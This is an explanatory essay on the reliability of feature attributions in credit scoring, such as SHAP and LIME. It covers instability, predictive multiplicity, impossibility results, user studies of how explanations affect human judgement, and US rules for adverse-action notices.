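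LIME can make the same mistake. Suppose it draws 16 artificial applicants and weights them equally. If all four combinations of Ben's two features appear equally often, the coefficients are 0.30 for the late payment and 0.40 for the short history. In an unlucky draw, 12 applicants might have a short history and four a late payment, and three would have both. The coefficients would then be 0.40 for the late payment and 0.30 for the short history. The late payment now ranks first because it raises the score more for applicants with a short history, who make up most of the sample.

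In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often explanations of the same prediction disagree, using four datasets and five types of model. They explained each test case five times with the same trained model, using a different random set of 100 background rows each time. They then compared the top three features in every pair of runs, and counted a difference only if it was larger than expected between two lightly shuffled copies of the same ranking.

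For a neural network designed for tabular data, the top three features differed by that much in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The worst results came from a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. On two small datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs. The paper's opening example, a loan applicant whose two explanations share no top-three feature, comes from one of those small datasets and is probably an extreme case.

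The attributions hardly changed in size, but the rankings changed because several features had such similar attributions that a small shift could swap their order. For several models of the 45,000 borrowers, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Using more samples makes explanations more stable but takes longer. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain predictions for 9,000 borrowers on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, a lender could explain one disputed refusal five times in under a minute, even if it could not do so for every customer. Hwang and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations became more stable as the background data grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. For tree models, TreeSHAP avoids the problem because it does not sample.

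Another remedy is to replace the background rows with a few typical profiles calculated by a clustering algorithm. This made repeated runs agree much better, but the explanations often differed from those calculated with all the training data. For a decision tree trained on the 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed markedly from that reference in 89% of cases with typical profiles, but in only 6% with random rows.

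A user can also report an interval. If the software runs R times, a 95% interval for the average result is

average ± t × s / √R,

where s is the standard deviation across runs and t is about 2.78 for five runs. To decide which of two features comes first, the user should calculate the interval for the gap between them. Suppose that in five runs an applicant's late payments lead her short history by 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.04 and −0.02. The average lead is 0.02, but the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. The lender should name both reasons without ranking them. This interval covers only sampling error, so it would not reveal a badly chosen baseline.

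For LIME, Hwang and colleagues cite measures of whether repeated runs select the same features and give them similar coefficients.

### Small changes in the case

Two nearly identical applicants can also get different explanations. In 2018 the computer scientists David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a measure of this kind of instability:

instability at x = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ near x.

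Here x is the applicant, x′ is a slightly changed version of her, φ gives the attributions, and the double bars measure distance. A high value means a small change in the applicant can greatly change her explanation. The user has to decide how near x′ must be to x and put the features on comparable scales.

High instability is not always a fault in the explanation. Suppose a model looks only at income if an applicant's oldest account is less than 24 months old, and only at late payments if the account is older. Either problem gives a score of 0.40, and its absence gives 0.10. One applicant has both a low income and a late payment. The baseline is someone with neither problem and a ten-year-old account. The exact Shapley values are:

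| Age of oldest account | Score | Late payment | Low income | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 months | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 24 months | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A one-month difference changes the explanation by 0.21 on this measure, although the score stays the same. The change reflects a real difference in the model's behavior, because removing the late payment would bring the applicant's score to 0.10 at 24 months but would not affect it at 23 months.

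To find out whether instability comes from the model, a builder can repeat the comparison with an exact method or many more samples. If the difference between the two applicants' explanations disappears, it came from sampling error. If it remains, the model treats the applicants differently, and the builder should ask whether the 24-month cutoff makes sense. An explanation method that smoothed out this difference would hide the cutoff from the builder.

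Explanations also cannot always be both stable and useful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions that change smoothly from case to case can fail to show which change would help an applicant. This can happen near a decision boundary, where the direction of the helpful change switches.

### Models of nearly equal accuracy

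An AutoML leaderboard often contains several models that are about equally accurate but would lead to different decisions about the same person. The lender refused the loan applicant partly because it happened to deploy the ensemble, which scored her at 0.28, above the cutoff of 0.25. CatBoost (0.21) and XGBoost (0.24) both scored her below the cutoff. If the lender's models were as accurate as those in the census run, all three would be within one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

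Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and define two measures of it. Both start from a baseline model h₀, usually the one that the lender would deploy, and a tolerance ε. The set of competing models is

S = all models h with error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε.

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change:

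ambiguity = (number of people i for whom some h in S has h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)) / n.

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender switched to a single competing model:

discrepancy = the largest value, over all h in S, of (number of people i with h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)) / n.

Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, switching to CatBoost would change the decision for 60 and switching to XGBoost would change it for 50, with 20 applicants in both groups. The discrepancy is 6%, and the ambiguity is (60 + 50 − 20) / 1,000 = 9%.

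The more accurate a model is, the less often another model of similar accuracy can disagree with it. If two models give a person different yes-or-no predictions, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their error rates added together. If the second model's error rate is at most ε above that of the first, h₀, the discrepancy is at most 2 × error(h₀) + ε. For an error rate of 15% and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is 31%.

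Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for simple linear models that predict whether people will reoffend or miss a court date. On one dataset from the COMPAS tool, models within one percentage point of the best gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In predictions of violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

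The researchers searched for competing models with an optimisation method that covers every possible linear model. When they instead trained 1,100 models by varying a few settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the COMPAS dataset. A leaderboard is a similar but much smaller sample of models. It is important for the lender to know if those models disagree about someone, but even if they agree, other equally accurate models might disagree.

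The right tolerance depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes. For products that report risk scores, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures by counting the people whose score changes by at least a chosen amount. With a threshold of 0.05, the loan applicant is counted because CatBoost scored her 0.07 lower, but XGBoost's difference of 0.04 would not be enough.

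The lender can take H2O's list of every model's prediction for one row, ignore the models that are clearly less accurate, and see whether the remaining predictions fall on both sides of the cutoff. If they do, a person should review the case. Marx and colleagues suggest that organisations consider giving people the favourable prediction when competing models conflict.

### Explanations across those models

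Models can also reach the same decision for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. CatBoost and XGBoost would both approve the loan applicant, but the largest attribution is for her short history in CatBoost (+0.08) and for her late payments in XGBoost (+0.11). Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference. But the paper warns that different attributions do not prove that two models work differently internally.

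Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) compared similarly accurate AutoML models in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*. They ran H2O on 35 datasets with numeric outcomes and kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best. For each dataset, they averaged these models' partial dependence curves for a feature, drew a 95% confidence band around the average, and measured how much of the best model's curve lay inside it. Less than 70% of the curve was inside the band in 15 of the 29 datasets where they could make the comparison. In a dataset on forest fires, 21 of 22 models were within the 5% limit, but only 14% of the best model's curve was inside the band.

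The best model's curve also tended to fall outside the band more often when a larger share of models was nearly as good. This is partly because the band shows the uncertainty of the average, so it narrows as more models are added, even if they differ from one another as much as before. The study also concerns average effects, so it shows that the best model's global explanation can be unusual among models that are nearly as good, but not how often explanations of single predictions change.

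Hwang and colleagues retrained the same type of model from different random starting points and compared the explanations of single predictions. On small datasets, retraining generally changed SHAP explanations more than resampling the background data did, but on large datasets resampling changed them more. A clinic with a few hundred patients should therefore worry more about its choice of model than about the number of SHAP samples.

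This freedom invites abuse. Someone could look through near-equal models and choose the one with the most convenient explanation, a practice known as x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure the risk as

1 − (the largest share of near-equal models that have any one feature in their top k).

If only four of ten models have the most widely shared feature in their top three, the result is 0.6. On 28 datasets, H2O produced smaller sets of near-equal models than AutoGluon, and the predictions and explanations of H2O's models varied much more.

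The comparison is limited because the researchers capped H2O at 20 models due to memory problems and did not calculate importance the same way for every model. A low result can also be misleading, because one shared feature is enough to bring it to zero. For example, the result would be zero if ten models all had income in their top three features, even if they disagreed about everything else.

A dishonest builder can also manipulate explanations, for instance to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes this danger.

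Correlated features make some of this disagreement unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. To see why, suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on savings, which closely track income. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one has to put one feature ahead of the other, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. A lender can give up completeness and report income and savings as tied.

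Averaging explanations over many models is another option, but it can produce an explanation that fits none of them. If half the models attribute +0.20 to late payments and nothing to history, and the other half do the reverse, the average is +0.10 for each. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether the explanations cluster around a single one before averaging them. An average also describes the whole set of models rather than the one that made the decision. If the lender used the ensemble, the applicant may reasonably ask what equally accurate models would have done, but the reason for her refusal lies in the ensemble.

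### What exact attributions cannot show

Even an exact attribution for the deployed model may not show how the score would change if the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the attributions add up to the score's difference from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both conditions.

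The theorem applies when the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes that interests the user, and the type of model is flexible enough to behave quite differently inside and outside that range. Most neural networks are flexible enough.

For example, a model might have only one feature, debt. The applicant owes $10,000, while half the baseline group owes $2,000 and the other half owes $20,000.

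| Debt | $2,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the applicant's score minus the baseline average, so with only one feature, the attribution equals that difference. Models A and B both give her debt an attribution of +0.10, but paying off $1,000 would lower her score under A and raise it under B. Models A and C respond identically to small changes in her debt, yet their attributions have opposite signs. Changing a model's scores at debt levels far from hers changes the baseline average, which can give the attribution any value without changing how the model behaves near her.

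The theorem covers any attempt to choose between two such behaviours from the attribution alone. Let p be the chance of a correct answer when the score rises with debt, and q the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model of that kind. Then

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

Real models are not chosen to be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They prove that, for one family of very simple formulas, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of models. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment, while LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

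The experiments did not include decision trees, and the theorem's exact assumptions do not cover models whose predictions change in steps, as a tree's do. But a tree could produce every score in the table above, so the same mistake is possible. The results show that users should not read "+0.10 for debt" as "less debt would help", but not that SHAP fails at its own task of dividing the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features.

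### Features unrelated to the outcome

An attribution can also describe the model correctly but mislead readers about the world. Haufe and colleagues give a simple example of a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the outcome but helps a model remove noise from another feature, as age does in their blood pressure case. If X₁ = Y − X₂, and X₂ is unrelated to the outcome Y, the best model adds X₁ and X₂ to recover Y exactly, so it needs X₂ even though X₂ alone can't predict Y.

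A lender could meet the same problem with bank balances. Suppose it records each applicant's balance on the day she applies. Half apply just after payday, when their balance is $2,000 higher than usual. The timing has nothing to do with whether they repay. A good model corrects for it:

risk = 0.50 − 0.10 × balance + 0.20 × P,

where the balance is in thousands of dollars and P is 1 just after payday and 0 otherwise. The average balance is $3,000 and the average risk is 0.30.

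An applicant with $3,000 applies just after payday and scores 0.40. Her balance is average, so its attribution is zero, and the whole difference of +0.10 is attributed to payday. A loan officer might conclude that people who apply after payday are riskier, which is false. The applicant might conclude that she should have applied earlier, but her balance would then have been $1,000 and her score would still have been 0.40.

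Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals among the methods that can give importance to suppressors. They argue that these methods cannot reliably show whether a model is sound, which features are related to an outcome, or where to intervene. Simple, readable models such as the payday formula have the same limitation, and its coefficient of +0.20 is just as easy to misinterpret.

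With the same recorded balance and P = 0, the model would have scored the applicant at 0.20, so payday did affect the calculation. The attribution is still useful to someone checking the formula, though someone studying why people default does not need it.

### Testing a precise question directly

Much of the disagreement between methods is therefore legitimate, because they are used to answer different questions. Resetting Ben's late payment lowers his score by 0.50, while the late payment's Shapley value is 0.30. Both figures are correct, but their average, 0.40, is not the answer to either question. Bilodeau and colleagues and Haufe and colleagues both conclude that researchers should first define the question and then choose or design a method for it.

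Once the question is precise, the user can often test it without an attribution:

| Question | Direct test |
|---|---|
| Would she have been approved with one late payment instead of three? | Change that entry and run the deployed pipeline again |
| Does her score depend on her debt at all, if nothing else changes? | Run the pipeline with many different debts |
| Would an equally accurate model have approved her? | Score her with the other top models on the leaderboard |
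| Do people who apply after payday default more often? | Compare default rates in the past data |

For the second question, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose that the score can't change by more than L for each unit of the feature, and that the user tries n random values within a range of width δ. If the score changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, the chance of detecting it is at least

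1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The limit L matters because a tree's score can jump at a cut point that all five values miss. Testing many features together is much harder. In the paper's example with ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Many questions about one applicant can be answered with only a few runs of the pipeline. For example, if an applicant has three late payments, the lender can see how they affected her score by running the pipeline with zero, one, two and three late payments, and can show her all four results.

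## What explanations do to the judgement of the people who use them

A loan officer who sees those four results still has to decide whether to follow the model's score. An explanation can affect her in several ways, which studies often merge. She may like the explanation because it seems clear and useful. She may understand the model better, so that she could predict its score for another applicant. She may also trust the model more, or make a better decision about this applicant. Only better decisions show that a local explanation helps the applicant.

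Greater trust can even make decisions worse. Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them:

| | Follows the model when it is right | Follows the model when it is wrong | Times she follows it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| Score with explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

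With explanations, the user follows the model ten more times than she does without them, and makes two more mistakes. If researchers only asked her how much she trusted the model, they would think the explanations had worked. To detect the harm, they have to include cases where the model is wrong and record what she decides.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) measured trust in a loan-approval game. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 when people could query the model. Participants also used a deliberately poor model that was right only about 65% of the time, and they accepted its decisions more readily if they could follow or challenge its reasoning. The game logged every decision, but the paper reports only the ratings, so the results don't show whether the extra trust was misplaced. The ratings are also weak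 evidence, because the study had only 15 participants spread over four conditions.

### What AutoML users say about explanations

Abarca and colleagues tested their explanation module for DashAI with ten novices and ten machine-learning experts, in sessions of about an hour. All 20 could produce and interpret a permutation-importance ranking, and 18 could do the same with a partial dependence plot. Only 16 could do so with KernelSHAP, the only one of these methods that explains a single prediction.

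Participants gave the explanations a median rating of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for qualities such as completeness. Novices gave higher ratings than experts, who wanted more detail, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system and their sense that they could predict its behaviour. The study cannot establish this, because nobody used DashAI without explanations. It also did not test whether participants would notice a wrong prediction. Novices usually have no way to check whether an explanation is accurate, so their accuracy ratings mostly show that the explanations seemed plausible.

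Zöller and colleagues ran a larger study of XAutoML, an interactive tool for inspecting the models that an AutoML run produces. The 36 participants, who were domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers, first ranked 24 kinds of information by how much each would help them trust AutoML. Nearly all put the model's performance first, and explanations of its behaviour generally came second.

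The same people later examined the results of an AutoML run, first in an ordinary notebook that showed the best pipeline and its test error, and then in XAutoML. They completed 96.2% of the tasks that required them to find information in the tool, and their ratings rose:

| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| Understands what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
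| Has enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| Would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

Everyone used the notebook first, so some of the increase may come from practice. The researchers also recruited partly among colleagues and contacts, and one of them sat in on each session, which may have made participants more generous in their ratings. Self-rated understanding was also a poor guide to actual understanding. Participants with less knowledge of machine learning tended to say they understood the model better. When the researchers questioned them, they repeated what the model was supposed to achieve and remained convinced that it would achieve it.

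The study also contains evidence of better judgement. Most domain experts quickly rejected the model the AutoML tool had suggested, after looking at its performance and a small decision tree that imitated it. One AutoML researcher used XAutoML to examine a search algorithm, saw in under two minutes that it had begun to favour very short pipelines, and traced this to a bug. These benefits apply to people who choose or debug models. Participants without machine-learning knowledge paid less attention to the explanations of single predictions, and the study did not measure decisions about individual cases.

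A client may never see the software's own explanation. Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work, and six of them made their own charts. A software engineer at a finance company redrew the tool's charts for clients because they were "ugly, not informative, and not easy to understand", and preferred pictures to long text. Another participant warned that explaining why a feature has a value of 0.7 makes clients more confused, and that leaving out detail also stops others from copying the company's idea. Simplifying a chart is often sensible, but someone trying to convince a client may also remove the baseline or an awkward feature.

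### Faults that data scientists missed

Technical training does not protect people from misreading explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model of census incomes and planted six problems for them to find. Some participants used SHAP charts, while the others used the curves of a readable model from the InterpretML library.

For one of the six planted problems, the researchers imitated badly filled gaps in the data by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six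 problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no more likely to mention a suspicion. They also considered the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment.

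People who used the readable model answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP. This supports the case for readable models, although the two groups also saw different chart designs. Few people in either group raised doubts about the model or its data, and being able to read a curve doesn't necessarily lead someone to ask whether it makes sense.

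### Whether people notice a wrong prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how explanations affect judgement in four experiments with 3,800 people, mostly using New York apartment prices. Participants estimated each price with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions almost always made the same predictions.

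People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following the model would have helped them, because its estimates for ordinary apartments were better than theirs.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, so the predicted price was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout.

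Two changes to the procedure helped. In one experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a note on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the groups almost vanished. The formula described the whole model, so the study did not test SHAP or LIME. But a list of attributions gives a loan officer similar detail and could distract her in the same way.

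Jabbour and colleagues ran a related experiment with clinicians in 2023, using chest X-rays instead of a table. The 457 participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with help from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps of the areas that influenced the model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the difference could have been due to chance. An attribution in a table might make some biases easier to spot, because it names the feature. A doctor can see from "age: +0.30" that the model is responding to age, but would have to infer this from a highlighted bone on a heat map.

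Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Only the increase from adding the predictions was statistically significant.

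A study that includes only correct predictions can make explanations look better than they are. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), all the diagnostic advice participants received was correct, so anything that made them agree more often would have improved their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. In the example of the 100 applications, a study like this would have counted the four extra correct decisions and missed the six extra mistakes.

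### A trial with sleep specialists

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight specialists doing their normal work. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of breathing, brain activity and other signals. An AI system suggested where the arousals were, either from the start or after the specialists had made their own marks. For some recordings it gave only suggestions, and for others it also showed its confidence and the signals that had influenced each suggestion.

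The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed arousals against false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| | Team's score | AI's score alone | Team's score ÷ AI's score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| Review afterwards, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |
| Help from the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
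| Help from the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% in the review, but the specialists' own score rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The 30% comes from comparing ratios of the specialists' score to the AI's, which were 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did worse on the one with explanations, so most of the reported gain comes from dividing by a lower AI score. When the specialists had help from the start, they scored lower with explanations than without.

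The scores also measure agreement with the hospital's original marks, which came from the same source as the AI's training data, so following the AI tends to raise the scores. Kraft and colleagues also compared the review results with a consensus of the specialists' unaided marks and the hospital's marks. By this standard, the average score was 0.57 with or without the AI's help. With help, specialists found 84% of the arousals instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. They rarely deleted their own marks but added many of the AI's suggestions, and they generally added more when they saw explanations.

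The specialists still liked the explanations, rating the usefulness of the AI's help at 9.0 out of 10 with them and 7.4 without. All eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions, and seven would use the system as it was or with minor changes. A hospital that relied on these answers could adopt a slower procedure without getting better diagnoses. The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit, with only eight specialists and one recording per condition.

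### How a reasonable explanation misleads

People tend to agree with an explanation if it fits a story they already believe. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey found the SHAP charts convincing even though they had been rearranged and were wrong. The participant reasoned that a white, married person with a college education and a full-time job would have a high income, which "makes actual sense".

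Readers also read causes into contributions. Another participant approved of the model because it predicted higher incomes for widowed people, who were "more likely to inherit assets". The chart showed only how the model used marital status, and the participant added the explanation about inheritance. A loan officer can make the same mistake when she sees "+0.13 for late payments" and concludes that the applicant is careless with money.

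A short list of reasons can also keep people from looking elsewhere. If an AutoML tool replaces an applicant's missing account date with the average, the date gets an attribution of zero in a linear model, so it will not appear among her main reasons. The officer sees three sensible features and no sign that the tool filled in the date. A separate warning about missing values would help more than a longer list of attributions.

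The AI's suggestions can narrow people's attention even without explanations. One sleep specialist looked only at the moments the AI had marked and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. This worked well because the AI was fairly accurate on that recording, but the specialist would have missed any arousal that the AI missed. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often accepted even wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think.

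### Attributions rewritten as prose

Language models can turn a chart of attributions into a paragraph that a client or patient can read. Paterakis and colleagues, some of whom work for the AutoML company JADBio, propose an AI agent that runs explanation methods and writes a different account for each kind of user. Such written accounts could help the people who failed the KernelSHAP task in DashAI. They could also make people more likely to read contributions as causes, since ordinary prose links facts with words such as "because".

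Given the attributions for the refused applicant who scored 0.28, a language model might write:

> Your late payments suggest that you are struggling to manage your debts. Paying on time from now on will bring your risk down.

This is easy to read, but none of it follows from the attributions. The model has no information about why she paid late, and an attribution does not show how her score would change. The text also leaves out the baseline, her credit history and the fact that her income counted in her favour. A more careful version would be:

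> The model put your risk of default at 28%. The average for past applicants is 10%. Compared with that average, your three late payments raised your risk by 13 points, your short credit history raised it by 7, and your income lowered it by 2.

A lender can check the second version automatically by comparing each number and direction with the attributions. It could also use a fixed template and let the language model change only the wording around the numbers. Neither method would catch a wrong attribution, and fluent prose could make the error more convincing.

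Research on language models that explain their own answers does not settle whether rewriting a chart of another model's prediction as prose helps users. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians. One group worked without AI, and the others received a language model's advice as a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. Diagnostic accuracy was the right outcome to measure, but the language model produced both the diagnosis and the explanation. In an AutoML product, a separate model makes the prediction, and the language model has to describe that model's behaviour correctly. Researchers could test whether the prose helps by giving one group a chart and another group prose with the same numbers, and including cases where the prediction is wrong.

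### When explanations improve a decision

Explanations are most likely to help when people can check them against something else. Suppose an applicant earns $48,000 a year, but a clerk enters her monthly income of $4,000 in the yearly column. The model rejects her application, and the explanation shows that income added 0.20 to her score. A loan officer could not tell from the score alone which entry to check, but with the explanation and the applicant's payslip, the officer can find the error, correct it and run the model again.

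Explanations can also help when the user knows something that is not in the model's data. If the largest attribution is for unemployment and the officer has seen a signed contract for a job that starts on Monday, she has a specific reason to doubt the score. An officer who knows only what is in the table can judge whether the reasons sound plausible, but she has little basis for overruling them.

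Kraft and colleagues cite several studies that suggest who benefits:

- Bansal and colleagues found that explanations helped only when the AI was better than people working alone.
- Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians gained the most, while experts gained nothing significant.
- Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists became more accurate, and more willing to accept the AI's advice, with explanations of the features in a particular X-ray than with explanations based on typical examples.

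The second finding should be read with caution, because less experienced people have the most to learn from a good model but are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. One of the sleep specialists similarly said that AI help from the start was easier for experienced staff but "somewhat tempting for newcomers".

A lender can make checking more likely by having officers record their own view before they see the score, as in the apartment experiment that asked participants for estimates first. This takes longer, so the lender might do it only for scores near the cutoff and for unusual applications. The software should also flag applicants who differ greatly from those in the training data, since a note about the unusual apartment helped people notice the model's mistake.

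Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by secretly replacing the explanation with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test. Clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a list of feature contributions. The researchers had shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. If false contributions make people as confident as real ones do, the explanations are reassuring people without informing them.

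A lender could run a smaller test of this kind on past loans. It would pick some loans the model scored correctly and some it scored wrongly, show explanations to half of its officers, and count how often each group followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong. The main limitation is that the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so the test could show whether explanations help officers spot borrowers who will default, but not whether they help officers spot applicants the lender refused by mistake.

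## What the law requires a decision-maker to tell the person affected

A refused loan applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. In the United States, she is entitled to the lender's specific reasons. In the European Union, she can ask how an automated system used her data, and a newer law also covers decisions in which a person took part. None of these laws specifies an explanation method, so a lender has to work out whether its software's output meets the legal requirements.

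### Specific reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons in writing, or to tell her how to get them. Lawyers call the refusal an adverse action and the letter an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to include the principal reasons. The lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score.

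The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several details:

- The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- Each reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
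- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.
- The lender must name the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

The last rule could embarrass a lender that uses AutoML. If its model refused someone largely because of the weekday she opened her oldest account, the lender would have to tell her so. "Age of oldest account" comes from the same column, but it would not accurately describe what the model scored. The commentary does not say how far a lender may combine engineered features into one broader reason.

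A lender that has enough information to decide on an incomplete application, and refuses it, is not allowed to give the missing information as the reason. But a tree model can raise an applicant's risk score because her income is missing. The lender would then have to name the factors its model scored, but could not name the missing income. The commentary does not resolve this conflict. The safest course is to ask the applicant for the figure before scoring her.

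The reasons a lender gives must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If the model passes an applicant and an officer then refuses her, the notice must give the officer's reasons, and the model's attributions are irrelevant. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. A separate law requires lenders to list the key factors behind any credit score they used, but according to the commentary, that list does not replace the lender's own reasons.

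### Choosing the comparison group

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below a group's average. The group can be all applicants or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard on which more points are better and 80 are enough for a loan:

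| | Income | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Her shortfall against those who only just passed | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 30 | 40 |

A rejected applicant's main problem may be her income when the lender compares her with people who only just passed, but her payment history when it compares her with all applicants. The answers differ because many people who only just pass have poor payment histories and make up for them with high incomes. The lender may use either group. With two factors it would probably name both, but with 40 features and room for four reasons, the choice of group can decide which reasons she sees.

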